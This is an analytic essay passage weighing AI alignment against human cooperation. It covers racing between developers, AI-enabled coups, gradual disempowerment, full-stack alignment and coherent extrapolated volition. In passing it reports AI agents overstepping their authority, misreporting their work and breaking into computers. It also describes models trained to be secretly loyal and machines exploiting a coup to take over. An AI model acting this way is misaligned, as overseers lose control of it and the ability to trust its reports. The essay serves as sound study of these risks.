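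Yudkowsky thinks that human value is *fragile*, meaning that a powerful machine with a slightly wrong goal could produce a future with almost nothing of worth in it. Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply between people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday cases, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life.

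If an aligned machine has to be safe even as an unchecked ruler, it must meet a standard that perhaps no human meets, and it is hard to be confident that engineers can build one that does. If it only has to be safe within limits that others enforce, the task is much easier, but alignment relies on the kind of institutions that people use to restrain each other. This premise seems to me the weakest of the six. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a researcher can usually find out sooner whether an idea about machines has worked than whether an idea about people has.

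### 6. Other people already work on human cooperation

Economists, lawyers and diplomats already work on human conflict, so a computer scientist may add more by working on aligning machines, which those professions can't do. Some people in computing also work on human conflict. One person who replied to Miller noted that AI fairness researchers discuss "aligned with whom" in sophisticated ways, but that people who count alignment researchers usually leave them out.

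Christiano made a similar point about the community concerned with catastrophic AI risk. In 2021 he guessed that 10 to 20 per cent of its discussion was about situations with several AIs or several principals, compared with under 2 per cent of papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference. These were rough estimates, and a large share of a small field's discussion may still involve very few people.

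But diplomats don't usually design software, so their work doesn't show that anyone is building tools to help people agree. And if researchers should leave human cooperation to those who already work on it, perhaps they should also leave building obedient machines to the companies that sell them. Andrew Critch, co-author of the multiplicity thesis, made a similar argument in an exchange with Christiano.

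### The exchange between Christiano and Critch

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) began the exchange with a story about software that can manage a company. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and replace their remaining workers with software and robots. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case against them, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

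Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves rather than lose the companies' business, and the ending is the same each time. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since different people may lead and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. In the story, competition keeps the process going. One remedy is to give every AI system strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and another is to reduce the competition. Critch considers the two complementary and arguably both necessary.

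Christiano asked why the shareholders end up with nothing. A company whose AI served them well would compete just as hard, but then spend the proceeds on what they wanted, including food and air. He concluded that the AI systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that aligning each system well with its owner would basically prevent the disaster.

Critch replied that the boards would tell their AI chief executives to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. Each board would want the others to stop doing this, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement. He treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned that tiny shortfalls compound: 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central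 example of misalignment.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much competition disadvantages people who spend money on human ends. Suppose investors save 99 per cent of their income on average and one saves only 95 per cent. Christiano estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, her share would fall by closer to a third, which helps his case. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but he feared that ruthless groups would get ahead early through advantages too small to alarm a regulator.

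Christiano asked Critch to explain concretely why American and Chinese manufacturers would help each other to overwhelm both countries when each could earn more by guarding its own methods. Critch suggested that companies might agree on lower prices where both gained, and planned to address the confusion in another post. He put the chance that such a race between cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most.

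In practice, they disagreed about what to advise a new researcher. Critch thought she should work on bargaining and cooperation, because trillion-dollar companies were already trying to make their systems do what they wanted. He said he would change his mind if the companies stopped trying. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, and that early work could have a large effect. He also expected many customers to be fairly happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job, so commercial pressure might not make AI safe enough.

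Christiano and Critch both thought that the world would be better if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often, and that AI could make this easier or harder. They also agreed that working to make it easier was worthwhile, even for someone who cared only about preventing extinction. Christiano had read the story as implying that cooperation itself is the problem, but Critch said this wasn't his view. "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem," he wrote, and solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano answered that they seemed to broadly agree. Critch also stressed that he wasn't asking Christiano to give up alignment research.

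Christiano and Critch still differed over methods. Christiano expected improving cooperation between existing people and institutions to help more than technical research on groups of AIs or on collective choice. Critch thought that such research could also help existing institutions. His example was smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically and publicly.

They stopped at the question of how alignment research affects when companies release AI systems. Critch believed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage, which might be well short of the reliability humanity needs to survive. Christiano didn't think they could agree on many of these points and was happy to leave them to readers. Critch accepted this, partly because confidentiality agreements hide so much about companies' plans.

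Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that for any one person, being more interested in one of the two subjects matters more than the choice between them. Critch agreed enthusiastically. Shah still guessed that technical researchers could do more good by working on intent alignment.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra bears on the point where Christiano and Critch stopped. The model was better at finishing tasks, but OpenAI held it back because it didn't reliably stay within its authority, so the company required more than ability. But customers may not want an agent that oversteps and misreports what it has done, and a company that sells one risks lawsuits. OpenAI could therefore have made the same decision purely to protect its business, which is the motive Critch expected to set the standard.

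## The case against leaving human conflict for later

Critics have four separate reasons to doubt that people can safely wait to settle their differences until they have learned to control their machines. Rivalry may keep developers from making machines safe. One person may use an obedient machine to dominate everyone else. Well-behaved machines may still weaken people's habits of cooperation. And companies and governments may stop serving people even if every AI system inside them follows its instructions.

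### Rivals may accept less safe machines

Suppose two companies are racing to build a powerful AI system. Each can spend six months on safety tests or skip them. A tested system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and an untested one has a 20 per cent chance. A disaster leaves both companies with nothing. If both companies make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first, but a company that skips the tests always finishes before one that runs them.

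Each company values its own victory at 100. The table shows what it can expect if it values its rival's victory at 0 or at 70.

| Value of the rival's victory | What the rival does | Expected value of testing | Expected value of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tests | 49 | 80 |
| 0 | Skips | 0 | 40 |
| 70 | Tests | 83 | 80 |
| 70 | Skips | 56 | 68 |

If each company sees no value in its rival's victory, each does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both skip, and the risk of disaster rises from 2 to 20 per cent. If each thinks its rival would use the system nearly as well as it would, each prefers to test as long as it expects the other to. The machines and the tests are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the companies regard each other. Even in the second case they need some trust, because a company that expects its rival to skip will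 skip too.

The argument has three premises. Safety work takes time that a rival can use to get ahead, developers care a great deal about who gets ahead, and none of them can count on the others to hold back. If all three are true, human conflict is one of the obstacles to aligning machines, and nobody can put off dealing with it until the machines are aligned.

The best objection is that engineers could make the first premise false. If the tests took an afternoon, neither company would gain anything by skipping them, however much the two hated each other. On this view, faster safety techniques would help more than diplomacy. But developers have to decide what to do before such techniques exist, and a developer that saves five months on testing may use them to build a more powerful system that needs new tests. The events of 2026 give some idea of how developers behave in the meantime.

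In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the most direct evidence for the racing argument, because a company that presents itself as cautious made its caution depend on what its rivals were doing. The policy change doesn't show that any particular model became less safe, and in August Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

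OpenAI's conduct is evidence against the racing argument. After its own agents broke into other people's computers, it halted work with its most capable systems and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, without a binding promise from any rival to wait. Competition evidently doesn't always keep a developer from pausing, at least after a warning like that. The racing argument is more worrying for dangers that give no such warning.

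On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety concerns.

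A company can let evaluators in without falling far behind, but it would lose more ground by slowing down alone. The racing argument would predict this pattern of promises. A more mundane explanation is that no company can coordinate an industry by itself, so Anthropic could promise only what was in its power. Either way, the chief executives of two rival companies have publicly agreed that they have a problem neither can solve alone.

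On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord shows that fierce competitors can publicly accept the same rules. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so nobody yet knows whether the companies will keep to it when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

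The United States and China have also begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue after Trump met President Xi in September. The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. An incident channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, even if both continue to race. That would be worth having, but it doesn't slow either country down. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". In early October he put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". This shows that the government is organising itself, but not what it will ask of developers.

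Together, these events support the premise that developers are reluctant to promise restraint when their rivals do not. They provide little evidence of how much safety the world has lost as a result, since nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without rivals.

### An obedient machine strengthens whoever commands it

Someone who wants to seize a country today needs help from soldiers, officials and engineers, and many of them may refuse. Basu described this dependence on voluntary cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a small group replace those people with machines that don't refuse.

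They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him rather than to the law. The people who train a system could make it secretly loyal to them, so that it serves the public for years and then takes their side. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack faster than anyone could respond. At the river, the upper village's headman could never persuade his neighbours to stand at the gate with guns all summer, but he could have a machine do it.

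Better intent alignment makes most of this easier. A commenter in an online discussion pointed out that if someone told AI systems to take over a country, and they did so and handed it to him, we would naturally conclude that alignment was working.

Defenders of working on machines first can answer that developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. A system that obeys the law, and not just whoever is typing, would be useless to a plotter. Deciding what a machine should obey is still human-machine alignment, so on this view the danger is a reason to do more of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want developers to adopt rules against helping with coups and to check models for secret loyalties.

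But somebody has to write the refusal rule, and somebody else has to be able to find out if it has been removed. The people best placed to remove it are the heads of the companies and governments it is meant to restrain. A secret loyalty is also hard to find if the people who put it there run the inspection. So the technical remedy works only if several parties who don't fully trust each other can access and check the system, and deciding who those parties are is a problem between people. The rule also has to identify the lawful government, which is usually what the two sides in a coup are disputing.

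Ordinary alignment remains just as important. Another commenter argued that a plotter would have to trust his machines with enormous power and could not use many people to watch them. If the machines had aims of their own, his coup would be their best opportunity. Preventing coups therefore also closes off one way machines could take over.

### Ordinary wants

People may use AI selfishly without plotting anything. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that if researchers succeed in making AI systems do what people want, people will mostly use them to consume more. He bases this on how people spend money now. In a chart of American household spending in 2019, housing, vehicles and similar costs took up most of the budget, while gifts and charity took up 3.1 per cent. Aligned AI would in effect make people much richer, and Barnett sees little reason to think that wealth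 makes people selfless. They would also want to buy AI that works for them rather than for humanity in general, just as employers want the workers they hire to work for them.

Barnett is concerned for anyone who has no money to spend, though he doesn't regard selfishness as bad in itself. He writes that most people eat meat even though many privately say they dislike causing animals to suffer. He thinks AI systems might be more productive if they could suffer, in which case their owners would again have to choose between their own comfort and the suffering of others. He concludes that the moral value of solving alignment is uncertain and could be negative, though he also says that unaligned systems might have preferences people would like even less.

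A commenter objected that selfish wants are limited. A family can use only so many houses, so once everyone is extremely rich, most of the remaining wealth might go to the few people with large moral ambitions. Barnett replied that people today are far richer than their ancestors and don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. His reply doesn't quite settle the matter, because the amount people give grows with their wealth even if the share stays fixed. A household that gives 3.1 per cent of the $60,000 it spends gives $1,860. With ten times the money it would give $18,600, though it might also buy much more meat.

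Barnett's point gives limited support to the case for working on human conflict. Selfish people can cooperate, as the butcher and his customer do. And if the victims are animals or machines, the two villages could agree completely and still ignore them. Barnett does show that obedient machines won't improve what people ask for, so anyone who hopes for a more generous world needs another way to get there. One commenter suggested a way that begins with people as they are. Someone might buy an AI system that tricked her into keeping to her exercise plan, and a society might build one to restrain its members' selfishness for their children's sake. But the society's members would first have to agree to build it.

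### Well-behaved machines may weaken cooperation

Jonker worries about losing things like the two keepers' morning meetings at the sluice because he thinks people learn to cooperate by cooperating.

Jonker thinks the workplace is where people learn much of what they know about living with those who disagree with them. Most adults have to work, and most workers have to get along with strangers whose interests and opinions differ from theirs. He suggests that this is why American civil rights law focused so much on the workplace. Work also gives people loose acquaintances who tell them about jobs and ideas, and complex work may make them more confident in dealing with officials. If a machine makes an office more productive by reducing the need for colleagues to consult each other, the staff may get less practice at living with disagreement. Jonker concedes that another institution could take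 over the workplace's role, but denies that this would happen automatically.

He draws two conjectures from this. One is that automation replaces close working relationships with impersonal intermediaries, which takes influence away from the people who used to bring others together. His main example is financial trading. In the trading pits of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, traders shouted orders at each other. Being tall and loud helped, but so did returning favours and keeping one's word. The pit seemed so natural that an early proposal for electronic trading gave each trader a named figure on the screen, which could stand in only one electronic pit at a time.

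Traders today can place an order from anywhere without knowing who is on the other side. Often it is an algorithm, since high-speed automated trading makes up around half the volume on US exchanges. Some firms profit at the expense of small investors by using algorithms that are faster and hide their activity better than others. The markets for American and European government bonds are less automated. Banks there still buy through dealers, who trade with each other through brokers, and Jonker describes these relationships as closer and more cooperative.

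The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because electronic trading began in the 1980s and bond markets differ from share markets in many ways besides automation. Jonker finds a similar shift in advertising, where automated auctions have replaced long relationships between clients and agencies. He calls this a striking correlation but doesn't claim to have confirmed the conjecture.

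The new arrangement also has a benefit, because an anonymous exchange is open to people who are short, quiet or unknown, all of whom were at a disadvantage in the pit. Jonker largely accepts this. He says that close cooperation may decline while other kinds increase, and that people then have to decide which kinds they value. His argument is strongest as a reason to study the change before it is complete, because once the last two keepers who knew each other have retired, it will be hard to find out what their meetings did for the villages.

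Jonker's other conjecture is that social norms will change as people begin to treat each other more as they treat AI agents. Experiments have found that people see robots as male or female because of details such as lip colour, hair length, voice, or the robot's job, and that this affects how trustworthy or credible they find the robot. Before chatbots became common, the best-known AI assistants, Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, both had female names and voices. Since people pick up unconscious biases from their surroundings, Jonker fears that a life spent giving orders to female-sounding assistants may affect what people expect of women.

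Each step in this reasoning has some support, but Jonker offers no evidence for the last one, that people who use such assistants go on to treat women differently. In another experiment he cites, Kiesler and colleagues found in 1996 that people playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with other people than with computers, which makes that step look less certain. But they cooperated more with a computer that had a human voice or face. If habits do carry over from machines to people, perhaps they are most likely to do so when the machine seems human, as recent chatbots often do.

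Alignment techniques can themselves have effects of this kind. Jonker points out that if developers train a popular model on the judgements of one part of the population, other people may come to see those judgements as the proper ones, or may resent them. A model that does exactly what its raters approve of could then give two groups a new reason to quarrel.

This argument is less urgent than the one about coups, because these changes can be reversed. A company can rename its assistant, and two villages can send their keepers back to the sluice if the villagers notice they miss having them there. The argument gives researchers a reason to study people's relationships while introducing the machines, but they don't have to finish that study before aligning the machines.

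### Institutions may drift away from the people they serve

Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Much of what ordinary people get from these institutions depends on that need. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions will lose their reason to look after people when AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, and that institutions that insist on keeping humans involved will fall behind those that don't. They call the result *gradual disempowerment*.

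*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the economic, cultural and political parts of the process before criticising the idea. People lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions. AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy that runs on AI and has little need for voters. Each change can make the others worse. For example, citizens with no income have less influence over the state, and a state that doesn't need their taxes has less reason to give them an income.

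Oil-dependent countries give some idea of how this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Full-Stack Alignment* that states which rely on oil revenue rather than their people's productivity have often neglected those people despite enormous wealth.

Whether obedient AI would prevent gradual disempowerment depends on whom it obeys. In an online exchange, Kulveit argued that if a government's AI systems serve the state in general, officials may end up approving whatever the systems recommend. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic is on its way to becoming a dictatorship. His opponent asked why officials would give systems such goals, or fail to change them once they saw where they were leading. Kulveit thinks that large institutions already have interests of their own, and that the person nominally in charge often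 serves those interests more than they control the institution.

He illustrates this with the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in what they charged and could spend the money. The office still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what it charges or how the money is spent. Human owners might likewise remain rich on paper while having little say over what happens to their wealth.

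A commenter answered that kings had to be forced to give up power. Charles I was executed after he fought Parliament, rebels drove out James II, and the American colonies broke away by force. Later kings gave up their remaining powers politely because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. If AI systems replaced human rulers the same way, the change would resemble the violent takeover that Yudkowsky fears much more than a gradual decline. The tax office therefore shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is poor evidence that people would fail to notice the change.

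A similar dispute concerns money. People could own shares in the automated companies, ask aligned AI advisers to invest for them, and grow rich along with the machines. But their shares would be safe only if the state kept enforcing property rights. A pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing, because she can't fall back on a wage as a worker can. If everybody became a pensioner, people would rely more on the state while it relied less on them.

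*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. Human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might handle hard problems better and so give people more effective control over their lives. The essay also raises the possibility that people could deal with disempowerment as it emerges, because a slow process leaves time to respond. Early work on coups and machine takeovers is urgent because they may be impossible to resist by the time anyone sees them.

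That is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as an emergency. But people need power to respond, and gradual disempowerment takes that power away. A strike, for example, works only while the factory needs workers. Another participant in the exchange also doubted that even powerful people would cooperate easily, because there is often no obviously correct way to divide the gains, and each party may hold out for more.

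Jedlička argues instead that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes it worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People form movements, go on strike, pass laws and refuse to buy things. They also react to what they believe is coming. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may act long before it could. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a *social singularity*, in contrast to the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI development runs away from human control. He presents his historical comparisons as aids to thought, not predictions.

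If Jedlička is right, Kulveit and colleagues are wrong to expect a quiet slide, but the case for leaving human conflict for later gets weaker. Part of the conflict would be about AI itself, and it would arrive while engineers were still trying to make the machines safe. Some of it might be useful, since angry voters could force developers to be more careful. But it could also turn into a rivalry in which a government decides it has no time to test anything.

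### Aligning the whole stack

Edelman and colleagues propose *full-stack alignment*, which means aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time with what people value, without imposing any single idea of a good life. The stack consists of layers of institutions, each of which has information about people only from the layer below's measurements. In their example, a person wants meaningful connection with others. A recommender system, which chooses what to show her, records this as engagement. The company that owns the system counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Every layer may do its job faithfully while she spends her evenings scrolling instead of connecting with others.

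Edelman and colleagues blame part of the problem on how engineers and economists represent values. A ranking of preferences records that a person kept scrolling but not why, so it doesn't show whether she did so out of affection for her friends or compulsion. A written principle such as "be respectful" leaves some room for reasons, but doesn't specify what counts as a value or how to apply one in a new case. They want *thick models of value*, which would record what a person cares about, how it relates to her other values, and which shared norms it depends on.

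In one early method, a language model interviews people about what they would consider in a difficult situation, such as advising a girl who has written to a chatbot for help. After reflecting, people who began with a fixed answer from the Bible mentioned things like the chance for her to consult more experienced mentors. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another has become wiser, and an algorithm combines these judgements to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is encouraging, but the question was about a chatbot's advice, and participants had little at stake if their value lost.

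One proposal for markets is an AI intermediary that bargains for thousands of customers at once. It would, for example, pay a fitness company according to how much healthier and livelier its members became rather than how many paid their fees. This would change what the company is paid for, which making its software more obedient could not do. Related proposals include AI negotiators that make commitments based on shared values, and democratic bodies that can respond to AI as quickly as it acts.

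Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. An intermediary that pays for wellbeing needs a way to measure it, and companies will learn to optimize for that measure, as they did for engagement. The intermediary would also be a powerful new institution, and like any other, it could drift from its customers' interests. Edelman and colleagues list manipulation and the cost of measurement among their open questions.

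The proposal is more convincing about why obedient systems can serve people badly than about whether anyone can fix the problem. It also leaves people much to settle among themselves. For example, the two villages could switch from paying the company that runs their gate by the hour to paying it by the harvest, but they would first have to agree on whose harvest to count.

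## Whether people's values would converge, and what bargains can do if not

The two villages might agree on whose harvest to count if the villagers knew more and had talked it over for longer. In that case, their quarrel comes from ignorance and haste, and a machine that could predict their eventual agreement might act on it now. If they would still disagree, they need a bargain that doesn't depend on either side changing its mind.

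### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known hope that people's values would converge comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He asked what a superintelligent machine should do if engineers could get it to do whatever they chose, and he started with the case of one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts.

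The machine would extrapolate a person's volition by predicting what he would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further alongside other people. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

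The machine would do this for everyone alive and act where the results *cohere*, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few oppose them strongly. A weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings.

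The proposal therefore needs only partial convergence. Where people's extrapolated wishes contradict themselves or could go many ways, Yudkowsky wanted the machine to leave options open, and to shut down safely if this happened nearly everywhere. But leaving options open is harder with a sluice gate, since every setting favours somebody. Arbital describes a similar case, in which a helper can bring only one kind of juice to two thirsty people. If there is none that both like, Arbital suggests flipping a coin to decide who comes first, then choosing a juice that person likes and the other doesn't much mind. This is a sensible and fair way to aggregate their preferences, but it doesn't depend on those preferences converging.

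Yudkowsky also hoped that the proposal would give people less reason to fight over the machine. He imagined members of al-Qaeda who were building a superintelligence, feared making a mistake, and asked themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew with the same job. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, so they might instead tell him to act on what he would think if he knew more, and to include the rest of the world in case his own errors ran too deep. Yudkowsky concluded that they should take the same advice themselves.

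Each side can accept this because each expects better-informed people to agree with it. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it, and concedes that such agreement is easier before anyone has seen the answer. At least one side will be disappointed and, like the village that bet on a dry Monday, might want to leave the deal.

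Yudkowsky also worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would care about being good even after extrapolation, and that the rest would let anyone with a powerful computer create minds and torture them. He refused to rule this out with a list of rights. He thought that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the machine off but not change what it did. He also wrote that he might abandon the whole idea within a year. Arbital still presents it as an ideal, but one far too difficult for a first attempt at such a machine.

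### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's challenge to Yudkowsky, that the fear of slightly wrong goals should extend from machines to people, rests on an argument of roughly this form:

1. After AI becomes powerful enough, somebody or something will reshape the world as far as it can to fit its own values.
2. When an agent pursues its values that far, even a small difference between its values and yours makes the result nearly worthless to you.
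3. People's values differ, and would still differ after they had reflected.
4. So a future shaped by one person's values would be nearly worthless to most other people.

The second premise draws on *extremal Goodhart*, the idea that two standards that agree about ordinary options can disagree completely about extreme ones. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander. Some train lines around San Francisco share a stretch of track, so it doesn't matter which one you take between stations on that stretch. After the lines split, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs. Most moral decisions are like trips on the shared stretch, because on nearly every moral view giving to charity is good and robbing the poor is bad. A being with unlimited power would pursue its values to extremes, where those views can disagree.

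For the third premise, Carlsmith looks at futures that Yudkowsky considers ruined, such as one where people repeat a single perfect experience forever and another where they live inside machines that give them pleasant illusions. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with such futures. If they would still be content after reflection, Yudkowsky should fear them for the same reason he fears a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even people who agree that pleasure is all that matters might disagree about which kind is best, and fill the universe with different kinds.

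Defenders could hope that reflection would make all these people's values converge, but Yudkowsky denies that it would do so for machines. He argues that an agent with a false belief can learn from its failed predictions, but nothing comparable corrects its goals, so thinking harder about them could lead it to almost any goals. Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, adds that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of drives, and that small details will determine how they resolve it. Carlsmith asks which part of this isn't true of people, whose minds are also a tangle.

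The reasoning is also hard to limit to other people. A woman who fears everyone whose values differ slightly from her own should also fear who she will be next year, since reading a book or falling in love may have changed her values by then. She could trust only the person she is at this moment. Carlsmith doesn't believe this conclusion and doesn't think Yudkowsky does, but uses it to show that at least one of the premises needs changing.

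### Four ways to resist it

Someone could deny that value is so fragile. Carlsmith notes that the argument from extreme options doesn't establish how large a difference in values must be before it does harm, and he thinks a great many people would make a far better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who says this about people has to consider whether it's also true of machines. If two humans can differ a good deal without ruining the world for each other, perhaps an AI system's values needn't match ours exactly either.

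Another reply is that people would converge because they have similar bodies, brains and upbringings. This could be true, but Carlsmith calls it a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and people disagree now despite having similar brains.

If selfish wants are limited, as Barnett's critic argued, very rich people might spend most of their money on causes they could agree about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, offers some evidence against relying on this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a return of 5 per cent, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that amount. Different donors also support opposing causes.

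The last reply, which has the most history behind it, is to reject the first premise by making sure nobody can reshape the world alone. Carlsmith thinks the alignment problem then looks less like a problem about values and more like one about the balance of power. He adds that dividing power isn't enough. If a thousand machines shared the world and none cared about people, people would still fare badly, so those who do care about people must hold some of the power.

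Carlsmith's argument doesn't prove that people's values would diverge. It works best against someone who believes both that tiny differences in values are fatal and that humanity can safely be treated as one party, because it is hard to defend the first belief without weakening the second. It also gives people who disagree a reason to each keep some power, which means they will have to bargain.

### Values that resist reflection

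Reflection can change people's values only if they are willing to reflect. Fanatical creeds forbid their followers to question them and treat doubters as enemies. A fanatic with a brilliant AI adviser may ask it how to spread the faith but never whether the faith is true. Reflection doesn't always change malevolent traits such as sadism either. Some people with these traits wish they didn't have them, as Fred wishes he didn't hate, but others think empathy is a weakness and would stay cruel however long they thought about it.

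These values are more dangerous than selfishness because they can make other people's suffering a goal. A selfish person doesn't mind his neighbours being happy if he loses nothing by it, but someone who wants the wicked to suffer won't be content until they do. Such a wish needn't come from a disturbed mind. Thomas Aquinas taught that the saints in heaven see the sufferings of the damned and are happier for it.

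Yudkowsky's partial answer is that many creeds make factual claims, and a believer who learned that those claims were false might drop the cruelty that depended on them. If Fred refuses even to consider that box A might be empty, but would be indignant to find it so, Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition "muddled", and a muddled wish has less influence. This doesn't help with a sadist who has no false beliefs and simply enjoys hurting people.

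How much harm a few such people could do depends on the procedure for combining everyone's wishes. A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one procedure. Suppose everybody's representatives negotiate, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. One per cent of people want to create a hell for all the others, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 to the other 99 per cent, the lottery is worth

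0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

That is worse than nothing, so the majority would do better to give the 1 per cent everything they asked for, in exchange for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the lottery as a starting point.

### What surveys can and can't show

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, authority, family and tolerance since the early 1980s. Forethought cites the survey's finding that as societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work, they tend to shift from traditional to secular values, and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. This pattern suggests convergence, but *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, analysed survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that countries had moved apart overall. The gap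 grew most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

Both findings can be true, because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. Suppose approval of divorce rises from 20 to 60 per cent in one country and from 15 to 25 per cent in another. Approval has risen in both, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 35. The slower country may or may not catch up later.

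These surveys record what people think now, but Yudkowsky's hope is about what they would think after far more reflection than anyone has done. Forethought gives several reasons why agreement today is weak evidence about that. People with very different ideals all want health and money because these are useful for almost any purpose, but once everyone has plenty of both, they may want to use them in incompatible ways. People also conform to avoid trouble. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, after intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Finally, people haven't reflected much yet, and views that are close now could end up far apart after much more reflection.

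Past moral progress isn't a safe guide either. Part of the shift towards liberal values may have come from who won the wars of the twentieth century, or from economies that rewarded educated and independent workers. Machines that do all the work could remove that reward. Some earlier reforms also happened because the victims organised and protested, which animals such as chickens can't do.

Disagreement today is also weak evidence, because people who disagree may still share the same values. Two people may quarrel over euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from legalizing it, and better information could settle that. The villages that each believe their own soil is better have the same sort of dispute. So the survey evidence of divergence doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but it doesn't support him either.

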